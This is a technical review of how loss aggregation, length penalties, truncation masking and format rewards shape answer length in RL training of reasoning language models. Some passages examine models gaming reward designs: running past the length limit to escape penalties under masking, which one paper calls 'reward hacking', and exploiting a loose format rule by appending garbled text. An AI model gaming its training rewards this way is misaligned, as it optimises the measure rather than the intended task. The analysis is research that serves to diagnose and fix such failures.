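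Huang and colleagues found the reverse when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wrong answers were systematically longer, and the token-level loss stayed far above zero, which means the wrong answers had more weight. The sample-level loss stayed close to zero.

The Balanced Aggregation paper treats the imbalance as a bias in its own right, although the unbiased gradient behind Dr. GRPO also contains it. Balanced Aggregation averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, then weights each average by the number of answers it covers. It had the best final score in three of the four combinations of model and training set tested, and the best peak score in two.

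The credit explanation is even weaker for questions that the model has already mastered. If all 16 answers are correct, every advantage is zero, so the loss gives no credit for length or anything else. When answers to such questions lengthen, the most likely cause is a habit that the model picked up on harder questions and now applies everywhere. "Inertia" is a reasonable name for this habit, which does not require a reward for length.

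A simplified calculation shows how the two losses could still push length in opposite directions. Imagine that a question has only four possible answers, all equally likely, and that an update changes the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its weight. That weight is $\hat{A}_i$ under a token-level loss and $\hat{A}_i/|o_i|$ under a sample-level loss. Leaving out positive factors, the average length $\bar{L}$ then changes by

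$$
\Delta\bar{L}_{\text{token}}\propto \mathrm{mean}_{\text{correct}}(|o|)-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{wrong}}(|o|)
$$

$$
\Delta\bar{L}_{\text{sample}}\propto \mathrm{mean}_{\text{wrong}}\big(1/|o|\big)-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{correct}}\big(1/|o|\big)
$$

The token-level loss depends on average answer lengths, which the longest answers affect most, while the sample-level loss depends on averages of inverse length (1/length), which the shortest answers affect most.

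| Correct answers (tokens) | Wrong answers (tokens) | Average length under token-level loss | Average length under sample-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 and 5,000 | 500 and 12,000 | falls | rises |
| 500 and 8,000 | 2,000 and 3,000 | rises | falls |

The first group contains a runaway wrong answer of 12,000 tokens. A sample-level loss does little to discourage it, because each token of the 500-token wrong answer gets 24 times the penalty of each token in the long one. This resembles what the DAPO team described. In the second group, the model reached one of its correct answers only after long reasoning. A token-level loss gives that answer full weight, while a sample-level loss mostly reinforces the short correct one. This resembles the Ring-Zero case. Neither loss favours length in every group. A real network cannot adjust each answer independently, so the calculation shows only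 which way length is likely to move.

### What differed between the two projects

Both teams started from base models, so the difference between base models and models that already reason does not explain the conflict. That difference does affect which loss works better. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compared the two losses on the base version of Qwen3-8B and the version with further training. The token-level loss worked better on the base model, but the further-trained model learned faster and reached higher final scores on most datasets with the sample-level loss.

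A more promising explanation is that the two setups produced different numbers of runaway answers. DAPO allowed 20,480 tokens from the start, so a weak model could produce pages of gibberish. Ring-Zero began with a limit of 4,000 tokens, doubled it every 800 steps, and gave no credit to answers that did not end properly. If the comparison of losses used similar settings, there were few runaway answers for a sample-level loss to underweight.

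The share of wrong answers may also affect length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that a sample-level loss shortens answers when accuracy is high and lengthens them when it is low. This can hardly be a direct effect in GRPO, because the correct and wrong answers in a group have equal total weight at any accuracy. Clipping can upset that balance, which is how the paper explains why answers shrank in its GSPO runs.

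Question difficulty can still affect length by changing which answers succeed. The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also takes images, in two runs with the same GSPO loss. Answer length collapsed when they trained on a mixed science dataset alone, and grew when they added DAPO's mathematics problems, which need more complex reasoning.

DAPO's token-level loss divides by the number of tokens in the group, whereas Ring-Zero's adds up all the terms without dividing. Under Ring-Zero's loss, a question whose answers total 160,000 tokens has ten times the weight of one whose answers total 16,000. This shifts training toward questions with long answers, which are probably the hard ones where more reasoning helps most.

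This cannot be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues also ran the DAPO algorithm on their own model, and answers again lengthened faster than under GRPO. DAPO's wider clipping range may have contributed.

The number of updates per batch can determine whether answers lengthen or shorten. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DAPO's default of 16 updates per batch, answers became shorter and scores fell. With one update per batch, answers lengthened steadily and scores did not fall.

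These differences make the two reports compatible. A token-level loss suppresses long, degenerate answers, as the DAPO team needed, and reinforces long, successful ones, as Ring-Zero's team needed. Neither result shows that one of the losses always makes answers longer.

### Shortening answers by self-distillation

Once the first stage had produced long reasoning, Tang and colleagues had to shorten it without losing what the model had learned. They had the trained model answer each question several times and kept the shortest correct answer. The model then reviewed that answer and marked redundant passages for removal. The team fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened answers for three epochs, then resumed reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned model with a sample-level loss and no KL penalty.

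The trillion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 88.1% after self-distillation and 92.5% after the second stage. On AIME problems that it and four models from other developers all solved, it averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as the others.

The second stage changed the starting model, the loss and the KL penalty together, so its success can't be attributed to the sample-level loss alone. Still, that loss probably does less harm at this stage, since it trained stably on the distilled model that Nohara and colleagues tested. Dividing by answer length also still keeps questions with long answers from dominating the batch. Tang and colleagues call their pipeline "a heuristic workaround" and would prefer a single objective that covers both reasoning quality and length.

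### Rewards for brevity that ended in collapse

A more direct remedy is to make the reward depend on length. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, which already writes long reasoning. They trained a small set of added weights with GRPO for 1,200 steps, sampling 16 answers per question. Apart from a format reward, the reward in their main comparison was

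$$
R=c+0.3\,c\Big(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\Big)-\beta\,(1-c)\Big(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\Big)
$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and $L$ is the limit of 8,192 tokens. The middle term is a bonus for short correct answers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the length term for wrong answers. The table gives accuracy and average answer length on 500 problems from MATH. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens per answer.

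| Step | β = 0, first seed | β = 0, second seed | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a positive $\beta$ collapsed, meaning that answers became too short for reasoning and accuracy fell sharply. With $\beta=0$, training collapsed with one random seed (the starting point for the run's random choices) but not with the other. Lee and colleagues conclude that penalizing the length of wrong answers is the primary cause of collapse, and that rewarding brevity only in correct answers is necessary but not sufficient for stability.

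The definition of $\beta$ does not support that conclusion. For a wrong answer, the last term equals $-\beta$ at zero length and rises to 0 at the length limit, so it penalizes short wrong answers most. The paper's theoretical argument instead assumes a reward of $-\beta\ell$, which falls as the answer gets longer. If the training code followed the printed formula, the $\beta$ term encouraged longer wrong answers. The results somewhat support this reading, because the run with the largest $\beta$ was the slowest to collapse.

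The order could be chance, though, because each positive value of $\beta$ had only one run. The apparent advantage of $\beta=0$ could also be chance. If four of the five runs were bound to collapse regardless of $\beta$, the survivor would be one of the two $\beta=0$ runs 40% of the time.

Two other rewards in the paper help separate the possible causes. One subtracts $0.3\,\ell/L$ from every answer, so it penalizes long wrong answers as well as long correct ones, and that run fell to 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens. The other, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer a flat −1. That run also collapsed, to 55.8% accuracy, so collapse does not require a length penalty on wrong answers. All of these failed runs rewarded correct answers for being shorter.

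GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make even a tiny bonus for brevity dangerous. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct, eight with 2,000 reasoning tokens and eight with 2,100. Their rewards differ by less than 0.004, but after the division the shorter answers have an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. That gap is as large as the one between correct and wrong answers in an evenly split group. The model would learn nothing from this question without the bonus, so all it learns is to be brief. An accurate model produces many such groups.

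The advantages do not shrink when the differences in length become trivial. For the same reason, a smaller coefficient offers little protection, because in a group of wrong answers a $\beta$ of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a $\beta$ of 0.10. The designers wanted a slight preference for brevity, but the loss formula made it a strong one, so the result is partly an objective artifact. Lee and colleagues describe a similar mechanism but overstate it, arguing that advantages grow toward infinity as the lengths in a group converge. But unequal rewards in a group of two always give +1 and −1, and no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.87.

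The surviving $\beta=0$ run also deteriorated, falling from 30.0% to 10.0% on AIME 2025 and from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Three collapsed runs scored between 30.1% and 32.5% on OlympiadBench, so the surviving run was "stable" on little more than the easier MATH problems. GRPO with no length term kept its accuracy on MATH while its answers became 26% shorter.

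ACOER, the paper's own method, gives a bonus only to correct answers, measures their length against a running average, and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. It reached 88.4% on MATH with 2,134 tokens and matched the original model's score on OlympiadBench. These figures come from a single run on one small model, and the two $\beta=0$ seeds show how much results can differ between runs.

### Length penalties without a reported collapse

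NVIDIA's prolonged training acquired a length penalty in its second version, ProRL v2, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented in August 2025. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* gives the formula. For an answer of $t$ tokens and a limit of $T$, training adds a multiple of

$$
\eta(t)=\eta_{\min}+\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big)
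$$

to the correctness reward. The term falls from $\eta_{\max}$ for an empty answer to $\eta_{\min}$ at the limit. It is steepest halfway and nearly flat at both ends, so the model gains little by shortening an answer that is already short. The penalty also runs on a schedule, for example 100 updates on and 500 off, to keep the model from getting trapped at short or fixed lengths.

As written, ProRL v2's formula penalizes long answers whether they are correct or wrong. Two other parts of the recipe probably matter more for stability. It discards groups in which all answers are correct or all are wrong, where length alone would decide the advantages. It also divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so small differences in length stay small.

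NVIDIA reports that overall accuracy kept improving between 2,000 and 3,000 steps, even though the team cut the length limit from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens. Because the limit also changed, the improvement does not show the effect of the penalty alone.

*Sample More to Think Less* (2025), the paper that introduced GFPO, also tested a variant that samples 16 answers and keeps the 8 with the highest reward per token. If wrong answers have negative rewards, dividing by length brings the longest ones closest to zero. The filter therefore keeps long wrong answers over short wrong ones, and training then makes those long answers less likely. This variant removed 84.6% of the excess length on AIME 2024 and 70.9% on AIME 2025. The failed replication by Nohara and colleagues tested the version that keeps the shortest answers, not this one.

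In the same study, Nohara and colleagues had more success with ALP, a penalty proportional to an answer's length and to the model's success rate on the question. It applies to wrong answers too, but is largest on easy questions. One ALP run failed after a numerical problem and succeeded when the team repeated it. The runs lasted 180 to 480 steps, which may have been too short for a slow collapse to appear.

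With ALP at its best setting, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 and used about 6,600 tokens per answer. Without a penalty, it scored 19.5% and used more than 12,000. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy in many of the comparisons, so accuracy was highest at an intermediate length.

As answers grew longer, however, the model's most frequent answer to a question was correct more often, even where the accuracy of individual answers had levelled off or begun to fall. Individual answers had become more scattered around the most frequent one. A user who samples many answers and takes a majority vote could therefore still benefit from the longer reasoning, though it would take more compute.

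## What happens to answers cut off at the length limit

A training run always has a maximum answer length, because a few endless answers would hold up the whole batch. An answer that reaches the maximum usually has no final result for the verifier to check, so it gets the same reward as a wrong answer. The limit therefore acts as a length penalty even when the developers didn't intend one.

### Why truncation corrupts the reward

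Suppose the model gives 16 answers to a question. Eight finish and are correct, four finish and are wrong, and four reach the length limit partway through sound reasoning that would have led to the right result. The verifier counts eight successes, so each truncated answer gets an advantage of −1. With a higher limit, there would have been 12 successes, and the same four answers would each have had an advantage of +0.58. Training therefore makes their reasoning less likely only because it reached the limit. This is the reverse of a reward exploit, since the reward penalises behaviour that the designers wanted.

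He and colleagues, who trained the Skywork-OR1 models, write the expected reward for a question as a product:

$$
\mathbb{E}[R]=p_{\text{finished}}\times a_{\text{finished}}
$$

Here $p_{\text{finished}}$ is the probability that an answer ends within the limit, and $a_{\text{finished}}$ is the accuracy of the answers that do. A model can raise its reward by solving more problems or by finishing more often, and finishing is easier to learn. When Skywork-OR1-Math-7B began training with an 8K limit, about 40% of its answers were truncated. That share fell sharply over the first 100 steps, which explains most of the early rise in training accuracy. The accuracy of finished answers also dropped sharply over those steps and began to recover only afterwards.

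That drop can happen without the reasoning getting worse. If 60% of answers finish and 70% of those are correct, overall accuracy is 42%. Suppose the model then shortens another 30% of its answers enough to fit, but these come from harder questions and only 40% are correct. If the answers that already finished are as accurate as before, overall accuracy rises to 54%, while the accuracy of finished answers falls from 70% to 60%.

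How often truncated answers are unfairly given zero reward depends on the length limit. *Part I* reports that with a limit of 20,000 tokens, truncated answers were mostly repetitive or would never have ended, so they deserved no reward. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, more of them were ordinary reasoning that hadn't finished. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit of 3,072 tokens to save computation. About a tenth of the answers were truncated at first, and the share fell as the model adapted. The paper acknowledges that this limit selects against long answers and that a higher limit might help models that depend on long reasoning.

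### Giving truncated answers no reward

The simplest option is to accept these errors and score every truncated answer as wrong. This did no lasting harm in the Skywork project. After the 8K stage, the team tested the model with a 32K limit and found about the same AIME 2024 accuracy as before training. The average answer had shrunk from roughly 12,500 tokens to 5,400. Both length and accuracy rose once the team raised the training limit.

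In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested a much tighter limit of 4,000 tokens on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Under GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell steadily as its answers became shorter. They attribute the drop partly to higher reward variance. Before training, they sampled 16 answers to each of 512 questions and measured the variance of the advantages under four length limits.

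| Limit (tokens) | Average advantage variance |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.29 |
| 12,000 | 0.30 |
| 8,000 | 0.32 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that tighter limits make GRPO's advantage estimates more biased, but their table is weak evidence for this. The variance of a reward that is always 0 or 1 cannot exceed 0.25, or about 0.27 with the usual correction for a sample of 16, so the table's figures must be something else. If they are variances of GRPO's normalized advantages, every group with both right and wrong answers contributes 1 and every uniform group contributes 0. The average is then the share of mixed groups, and a higher share is not in itself harmful. The paper's proof also wrongly treats the average of one divided by the standard deviation as growing with the spread of the rewards, when it shrinks.

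Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, instead of each group's own, still helped. Accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points above GRPO's at a similar answer length. One likely reason is that a tight limit leaves many groups with only one correct answer that finished in time. GRPO's per-group divisor gives that answer extra weight, even if it differed from the others only in being shorter.

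At the start of training, nearly half of the questions yielded 16 zeros, mostly because all 16 answers ran over the limit. Later, close to 40% yielded 16 correct answers. The model learns nothing when all 16 answers get the same score, so the team discarded these groups and drew new questions until the batch was full, a technique called dynamic sampling. Without it, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, whereas with it they shortened quickly and then grew again to use the available length.

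After training with the complete recipe, which also raised the upper clipping bound, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.4% before, and its average answer shrank from 13,241 tokens to 3,230. Scoring every truncated answer zero can therefore work well if the rest of the training method suits it.

With 16 attempts per problem, the original model solved 83.3% of the AIME problems at least once, and the trained model solved 75.2%. The trained model needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%. Liu and colleagues present this as a gain because those 256 short attempts took 85 seconds per question, while the original model's 16 long ones took 221 seconds. But the trained model's lower score for the same number of attempts suggests that some of the long reasoning it lost had been useful.

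### Leaving truncated answers out of the loss

The second option is to mask the loss on truncated answers so that they have no direct effect on the update. *DAPO* calls this overlong filtering. Adding it to plain GRPO raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36 and made training more stable.

Masking also lets a model avoid a penalty by running past the limit, because a wrong answer that finishes gets a negative advantage while a truncated one gets none. He et al. tested how much this matters by training the distilled 7-billion-parameter model with an 8K limit in three ways. One run had no mask. Another computed advantages from the whole group and then set those of truncated answers to zero. The third removed truncated answers before computing advantages, so they did not affect the group's mean or standard deviation.

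The next table works this out for a group of 16 with four correct answers, four wrong ones and eight truncated ones.

| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Truncated | Sum over the eight finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +4.62 |
| Mask after computing advantages | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | +4.62 |
| Mask before computing advantages | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

A positive sum in the last column means that training favours finished answers over truncated ones. When the mask comes first, the sum is always zero, so training no longer favours finishing. It then optimises only accuracy among finished answers, which the model can raise either by reasoning better or by letting its least promising attempts run over the limit.

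In the run with the mask applied first, the truncation rate rose steadily. The accuracy of finished answers kept improving, but overall training accuracy fell. The run with the mask applied later had results between those of this run and the unmasked run. So masking did let the model run long without penalty, at least when truncated answers were left out of the group entirely.

He and colleagues tested all three models with a 32K limit, where few answers are cut off, and found the same accuracy on AIME 2024. Training without a mask also gave much shorter answers. They suggest that the masked run may have learned less because a growing share of each batch was left out of the update. They did not use masks in their final recipe.

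They call the masked model's behaviour "a form of reward hacking", but it better fits the definition of an objective artifact. The verifier still gave truncated answers a reward of 0, and total reward fell, so the model was not collecting unearned reward. The mask created the incentive, and removing the mask was enough to fix the behaviour.

*DAPO* describes its filter only as masking the loss, which could mean either version. A difference in versions may explain part of why DAPO gained six points and Skywork gained none. Their starting points also differed, since DAPO began with a base model and a limit of 20,480 tokens.

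Experiments on coding models also found that masking truncated answers makes answers longer. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), masking a larger share of truncated answers made length grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Masking 30% of them sped up growth almost as much as masking all of them. With full masking, performance rose quickly and then declined. A conditional mask, which spares a truncated answer only if it meets further conditions such as not repeating itself, was more stable and ended with better performance than either full masking or none. This is a sensible compromise because it still penalizes repetitive answers but spares those that may have been heading toward a correct solution.

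Two other comparisons suggest that filtering is more useful when the limit is low. *Part I* trained Qwen3-8B and its base version and found substantial benefits at 8,000 tokens but much smaller ones at 20,000. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics and programming, reports that filtering helped at 8K and hurt at 32K. Both results would make sense if low limits mostly cut off sound reasoning and high limits mostly cut off loops, because filtering at a high limit would then keep training from discouraging the loops.

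Skywork's result at 8K does not fit this pattern. With 40% of answers truncated, a mask discards a large part of the batch, which may outweigh the benefit of a cleaner reward. *Part I* also says that the filter at 8,000 tokens gives the model an incentive to write concisely. That explanation is doubtful, because a mask only removes the penalty for exceeding the limit.

Masking may also help models that are given a higher length limit in use than in training. According to the model card *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, overlong filtering allowed the DeepCoder programming model to work with 64K tokens after training with 32K. This is plausible, since a model penalized for answers cut off at 32K learns to stop before it could use the extra tokens. But the developers also changed the clipping and removed two terms from the loss, so the filter may not be the only reason.

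### Penalizing length gradually near the limit

*DAPO*'s other remedy is a penalty that starts before the limit and grows toward it. The team calls it soft overlong punishment. For an answer of $|y|$ tokens, training adds this term to the correctness reward:

$$
R_{\text{length}}(y)=
\begin{cases}
0, & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt]
\dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[8pt]
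-1, & |y|>L_{\max}
\end{cases}
$$

The length limit $L_{\max}$ is 20,480 tokens and the penalty zone $L_{\text{cache}}$ is 4,096 tokens long, so the penalty begins at 16,384 tokens. An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone and receives a penalty of (16,384 − 18,432)/4,096 = −0.5. Because DAPO gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the total reward at this length is 0.5 for a correct answer and −1.5 for a wrong one.

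| Length (tokens) | Penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 or fewer | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Any correct answer, however long, scores higher than any wrong one. A truncated answer without a result scores −2, which is lower than the score for a short wrong answer, so a model can no longer avoid a penalty by running over the limit.

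The reward still drops by about 2 points at the limit, with or without the penalty. With it, sound reasoning that finishes just in time earns about 0, and the same reasoning cut off just before its conclusion earns −2. Without it, the rewards would be +1 and −1. The penalty can, however, make the model less likely to come near the limit, so that fewer good answers are cut off.

*DAPO* reports AIME 2024 scores as the team added one technique after another.

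| Technique added | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| Overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| Higher upper clipping bound (Clip-Higher) | 38 | +2 |
| Gradual overlong penalty | 41 | +3 |
| Token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

Each gain in the last column depends on what the recipe already contained, so it does not measure what the technique contributes on its own. The filter and the gradual penalty address the same problem, so whichever was added first would probably have shown most of their combined gain. The final objective printed in the paper contains no mask for truncated answers, so the penalty may have replaced the filter.

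Dynamic sampling may also have made the penalty safer by discarding groups in which every answer is correct. In those groups, GRPO would turn even a tiny penalty into a large advantage, as it can with rewards for brevity. Some of the final eight-point gain could come from this effect, though the table lists the whole gain under dynamic sampling.

The smaller gains could be noise. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports a standard deviation of 1.2 points for an AIME 2024 score averaged over 32 attempts per problem, and DAPO also averaged over 32 attempts. If DAPO's scores vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The rise from 38 to 41 is then less than two standard deviations, and differences between training runs would add more noise. The six-point gain with filtering is harder to explain by chance.

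Khatri and colleagues separated the effects better by starting from their complete recipe, ScaleRL, and changing one component at a time. Each run took 16,000 GPU-hours. To control length, ScaleRL normally interrupts the model at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens by inserting a sentence saying that time is up. The model then writes a final answer for the verifier to check, so it can still earn the reward if its reasoning has got far enough.

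In one of these runs, the team replaced interruptions with a version of DAPO's penalty that covered the last 2,000 of 14,000 tokens and applied only to correct answers. Performance did not improve. Because interruptions were already a working method of length control, this result does not show that the penalty is useless.

### Rising truncation as a warning sign

Khatri and colleagues found that unstable runs often had many truncated answers, and that the share sometimes rose during training. With 768 answers per batch, truncation rates of 10 to 15% typically destabilized a run, and performance then declined and did not recover without intervention. Their baseline recipe, which resembles GRPO, became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the rate passed 10%. The stable ScaleRL runs had lower rates.

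| ScaleRL run | Truncation rate |
|---|---|
| 8B model, 768 answers per batch | below 5% for more than 90% of training |
| 8B model, batch size 2,048 | occasionally close to 7% |
| 8B model, longer answers allowed (34K tokens) | briefly about 4%, then below 2% |
| Llama-4 Scout | below 2%, and below 1% for more than 90% of training |

The team attributes the breakdowns to having fewer usable answers in each batch. This would fit the larger batch remaining stable when 7% of answers were cut off, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Losing 15% of 768 answers leaves about 650, and ScaleRL also trained with a batch size of only 512, with an estimated performance ceiling of 0.605, against 0.610 for the standard batch.

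The kind of answers lost to truncation may matter more than the number. Truncation removes long answers, which probably come mostly from hard questions, so the remaining batch is a skewed sample of the task. Instability could also cause truncation, since a model that has begun to deteriorate may ramble or fail to produce its end token. Khatri and colleagues report a correlation between truncation and instability and recommend the truncation rate as a warning sign, but they do not show that truncation causes the instability.

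A high truncation rate at the start of training is less alarming than a rising one, especially for distilled models, which already write long answers before reinforcement learning starts. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B started with 40% of answers cut off and improved as the rate fell. In Skywork's run with the early mask, the rate rose while overall accuracy declined.

### Raising the limit in stages or keeping it fixed

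A low limit reduces the compute needed for training but cuts off more good answers. One response is to start low and raise the limit during training. Luo, Tan and colleagues did this with DeepScaleR, a mathematics model trained from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They started at 8K tokens, then raised the limit to 16K at step 1,040 and 24K at step 1,520. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 28.8% before training to 33%, 38% and 43% in the three stages.

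The run took 3,800 GPU-hours. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating DeepSeek-R1's training on a model of the same size would take 70,000, more than 18 times as many. Training in stages accounts for only part of the difference, because the estimate assumes about 8,000 steps with a context of at least 32K tokens, and DeepScaleR started from a model that could already reason.

He and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training the distilled 7-billion-parameter model once with a 16K limit throughout and once with an 8K limit that they raised to 16K at step 540. Both runs reached about 60% on AIME 2024. The run that started at 8K caught up within roughly 500 steps of the change and took around 100 fewer hours to train over 1,000 steps.

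An early stage with a low limit may also prepare the model for later ones. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* describes mathematics training with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and finally 32K. In the 8K stage, accuracy fell and then returned nearly to its starting level, yet skipping that stage and starting at 16K gave worse results. The authors suspect that the model learns to compress its reasoning at 8K and benefits from this when the limit rises. They also used harder questions in later stages, so the large gains at 16K and 24K do not come from the higher limits alone.

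NVIDIA started its prolonged training from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as DeepScaleR but kept the limit at 8K for seven of its eight successive runs. *Scaling Up RL* reports that answers first became shorter, then grew again as validation scores improved. In the second run, scores kept rising while length stayed about the same. When the team finally raised the limit to 16K, the model adapted quickly, but accuracy improved only marginally on hard mathematics such as AIME and more in other domains.

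The NVIDIA run shows that a model can keep improving for a long time without a higher limit, but not that a fixed limit is better than a staged one, because the limit was not the only difference between this run and DeepScaleR. The team spent about 16,000 GPU-hours, more than four times as many as DeepScaleR, on newer hardware, and trained on programming, science, puzzles and instruction-following as well as mathematics. It also restarted the optimizer several times and changed the reward during training.

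A low limit may still reduce the model's final performance. When Khatri and colleagues raised ScaleRL's generation length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model learned more slowly at first but eventually overtook the 14,000-token run. The estimated performance ceiling on held-out problems rose from 0.610 to 0.645, a larger difference than the 0.02 the team treats as its margin of error. This supports starting with a low limit to save computation and raising it before progress levels off.

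## Format rewards and models that do not stop after answering

Some models keep writing after they have stated a correct result, sometimes until they reach the length limit. The verifier can still find the result and give the full reward, unless a rule also requires the answer to end. Such a rule is usually part of the format reward, which depends on an answer's layout, not its correctness.

### What a format reward checks

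Most format rules concern tags around the reasoning, tags around the final answer, or a box around the result (made with a typesetting command). The answer tags and the box help the verifier find the result in what may be pages of text. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reasoning tags mark off the thought process so that researchers can interpret and study it.

Projects combine the checks for format and correctness in different ways. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used an especially strict rule to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. The model received +1 for the right format or −1 for the wrong one, plus 2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong answer, or −2 for an answer the scoring program could not read. The table below assumes that this program could not read badly formatted answers and that SimpleRL-Zoo's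 could.

| Reward rule | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | Wrong, right format | Wrong, wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (SimpleRL-Zoo's default) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness, read only from answer tags (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness plus thinking tags (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty for wrong format (a test in SimpleRL-Zoo) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
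| Logic-RL | 3 | −3 | −0.5 | −3 |

A separate format reward has its clearest effect on questions that the model cannot solve. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are wrong, but four have the right tags. With a reward for correctness alone, every advantage would be zero. With DeepSeek's sum of correctness and format rewards, the four tagged answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same values that four correct answers would have produced. This teaches a base model to use the tags quickly, but it also reinforces wrong answers that have them.

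### Garbled text after the answer

Tang and colleagues compared two format rules on their 104-billion-parameter model. The loose rule required only a pair of thinking tags and led to the garbled endings described earlier, with longer answers and a flat reward. The strict rule required thinking tags, then answer tags, then the end token. The model stopped properly under the strict rule, which the team used in every stage of training.

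The loose format rule had a gap that allowed the garbled text but did not reward it, so the model "exploits the loose format", as Tang and colleagues write, only in a weak sense. Once an answer contains its result, the reward is the same whatever follows, so the advantage is constant for all later tokens. The average gradient from those tokens is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient. At the first update on a fresh batch, training therefore makes the trailing text neither more nor less likely on average.

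Something other than the reward must then have made the text grow. Base models often fail to stop, as Zeng and colleagues observed early in their runs. Training may also add to the problem, because an answer that ends before it states a result earns nothing for correctness. This makes the end token less likely at that point, and the model could carry the habit over to the text after the result. Both explanations are speculative.

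The trailing text may also have kept the reward flat. Ring-Zero's first-stage loss sums a term for every token. If 10,000 tokens of garbage follow a 2,000-token solution, five-sixths of the terms come from text that doesn't affect the reward. These terms average out over many samples, but they add noise to each update.

The strict rule rewards the model for stopping even on questions it has mastered. If all 16 answers are correct but only eight end properly, those eight get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. According to Tang and colleagues, only answers that ended properly received "any credit". But their printed formula gives one point for format and one for correctness, so a correct answer that did not end properly would still get one point. Either the code withheld both points or the rule was less strict than they describe.

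The comparison introduced the answer tags and the end token together, but the end token probably caused the difference, since answer tags alone would still allow garbage after the closing tag. The strict rule did not limit length inside the tags, where the reasoning kept growing through what the team calls length inertia.

### Repeated answers and the "stop properly" penalty

A model that ends its answers correctly at the start of training can later fail to do so. NVIDIA began its prolonged training with a distilled model that wrote coherent reasoning. In the third of eight successive runs, the team added instruction-following tasks and continued training until answer length suddenly jumped. *Scaling Up RL* attributes the jump mainly to the model repeating its answer without producing an end token. In runs four and five, the team penalized answers that did not end correctly, and length fell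 modestly.

The new tasks are an obvious possible cause. They require properties such as a set number of paragraphs, and their prompts include no further formatting instructions. But the jump came only after further training, and the model might have developed the behavior without the new tasks.

The documentation for ProRL v2 gives a formula for such a penalty. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL* calls it the "stop properly" penalty. It multiplies the reward $R$ of a truncated answer by a coefficient $c$:

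$$
R'=
\begin{cases}
R, & \text{if the answer ends within the limit}\\
c\,R, & \text{if the limit cuts it off}
\end{cases}
\qquad 0\le c\le 1
$$

Setting $c=1$ removes the penalty. NVIDIA's example configuration uses $c=0$, so a truncated answer receives no reward. Suppose that in a group of 16 answers, 8 are correct and finish, 4 are correct but repeat themselves until they reach the length limit, and 4 finish with a wrong result. The table shows each answer's reward minus the group's average. ProRL v2 then normalizes these differences over the whole batch.

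| Coefficient $c$ | Correct and finished | Correct, then repeated to the limit | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | +0.375 | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When rewards are 0 or 1, this penalty is well targeted because it lowers the reward only for answers that contain a correct result but fail to end. Reasoning that is cut off before it reaches a result already scores 0, so the coefficient does not change its reward.

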